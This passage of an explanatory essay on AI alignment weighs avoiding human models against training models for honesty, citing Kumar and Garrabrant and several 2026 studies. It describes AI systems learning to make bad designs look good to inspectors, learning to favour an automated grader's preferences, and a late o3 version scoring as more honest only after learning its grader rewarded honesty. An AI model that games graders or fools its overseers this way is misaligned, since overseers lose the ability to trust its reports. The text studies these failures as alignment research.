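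Suppose 10% of the designs a system considers are good, all good designs look good, and 5% of the bad ones look good by accident. A design that looks good is then good with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.045), or 69%. If the system predicts what inspectors like and uses those predictions to make half of its bad designs look good, the probability drops to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or 18%, even though the inspectors are just as careful as before.

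Kumar and Garrabrant's other main worry is bugs. A programming error that reverses a system's goal is less dangerous if the goal is to solve puzzles than if it is to satisfy people. A small change can also turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them. They admit that leaving out models of people doesn't remove the problem entirely, because developers who keep adjusting a system until its designs pass inspection will also select for designs that fool the inspectors, although more slowly.

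They also explain why leaving people out is hard. For example, a transport network is for people, so even describing the task conveys something about them. It is also unclear how a system with no model of people could interpret a vague request, or how anyone would turn its skill at an abstract task into something people want. Avoiding human models also makes it hard for people to supervise a system's reasoning, because a system trained under that supervision is likely to learn about its supervisors.

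Training language models on human text largely settles whether they will model people, because representing what a writer believes, wants and overlooks helps predict what the writer will write next. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote in 2019 that a system trained in computer-generated worlds would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Their proposal to avoid human models remains practical for systems with narrower jobs, such as controlling a machine or searching for proofs.

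They also suggest replacing human feedback with an independent program where possible. For instance, when a program checks each step of a proof, good writing doesn't affect the result. But Højmark and colleagues' experiments used an automated grader, and the models learned to favour its preferences too. A system that no longer needs to model human psychology can still learn to model the program, so the replacement solves the problem only where passing the program's check is the same as doing the task.

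### The case for better models and training for honesty

The alternative is to accept that language models will model people and to train them to use that knowledge honestly. On this view, more detail about people is welcome, because a reporter that translates a complicated situation into human terms needs to represent those terms well, and Priya's assistant needs to predict which explanation she will understand.

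Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) took this approach at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They trained models in realistic situations from fields such as health and education, and rewarded traits including truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. The models also improved on several alignment tests that were not part of the training. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results in *Beneficial Trait RL*, using 100 training steps on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. They got much weaker results on other models, possibly because their training data were not good enough to improve them or because newer models had less room to improve.

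The content of the training seems to matter. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training a model to advise people facing their own dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on one such test to about zero, even though the test was a quite different task. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

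Learning from human text helps this approach because it gives a language model a representation of what honesty means to people, which training can build on. But the same text also describes flattery, exams and graders, and the reward for honest answers still comes from an overseer. A model can get that reward either by being honest or by learning which answers the overseer takes to be honest. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

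The promise test shows that a good honesty score can be misleading. After learning that their grader rewarded honesty, the late version of o3 broke its promise 9% of the time and the early version 24% of the time. Anyone who saw only these results would have thought the late version was much more honest.
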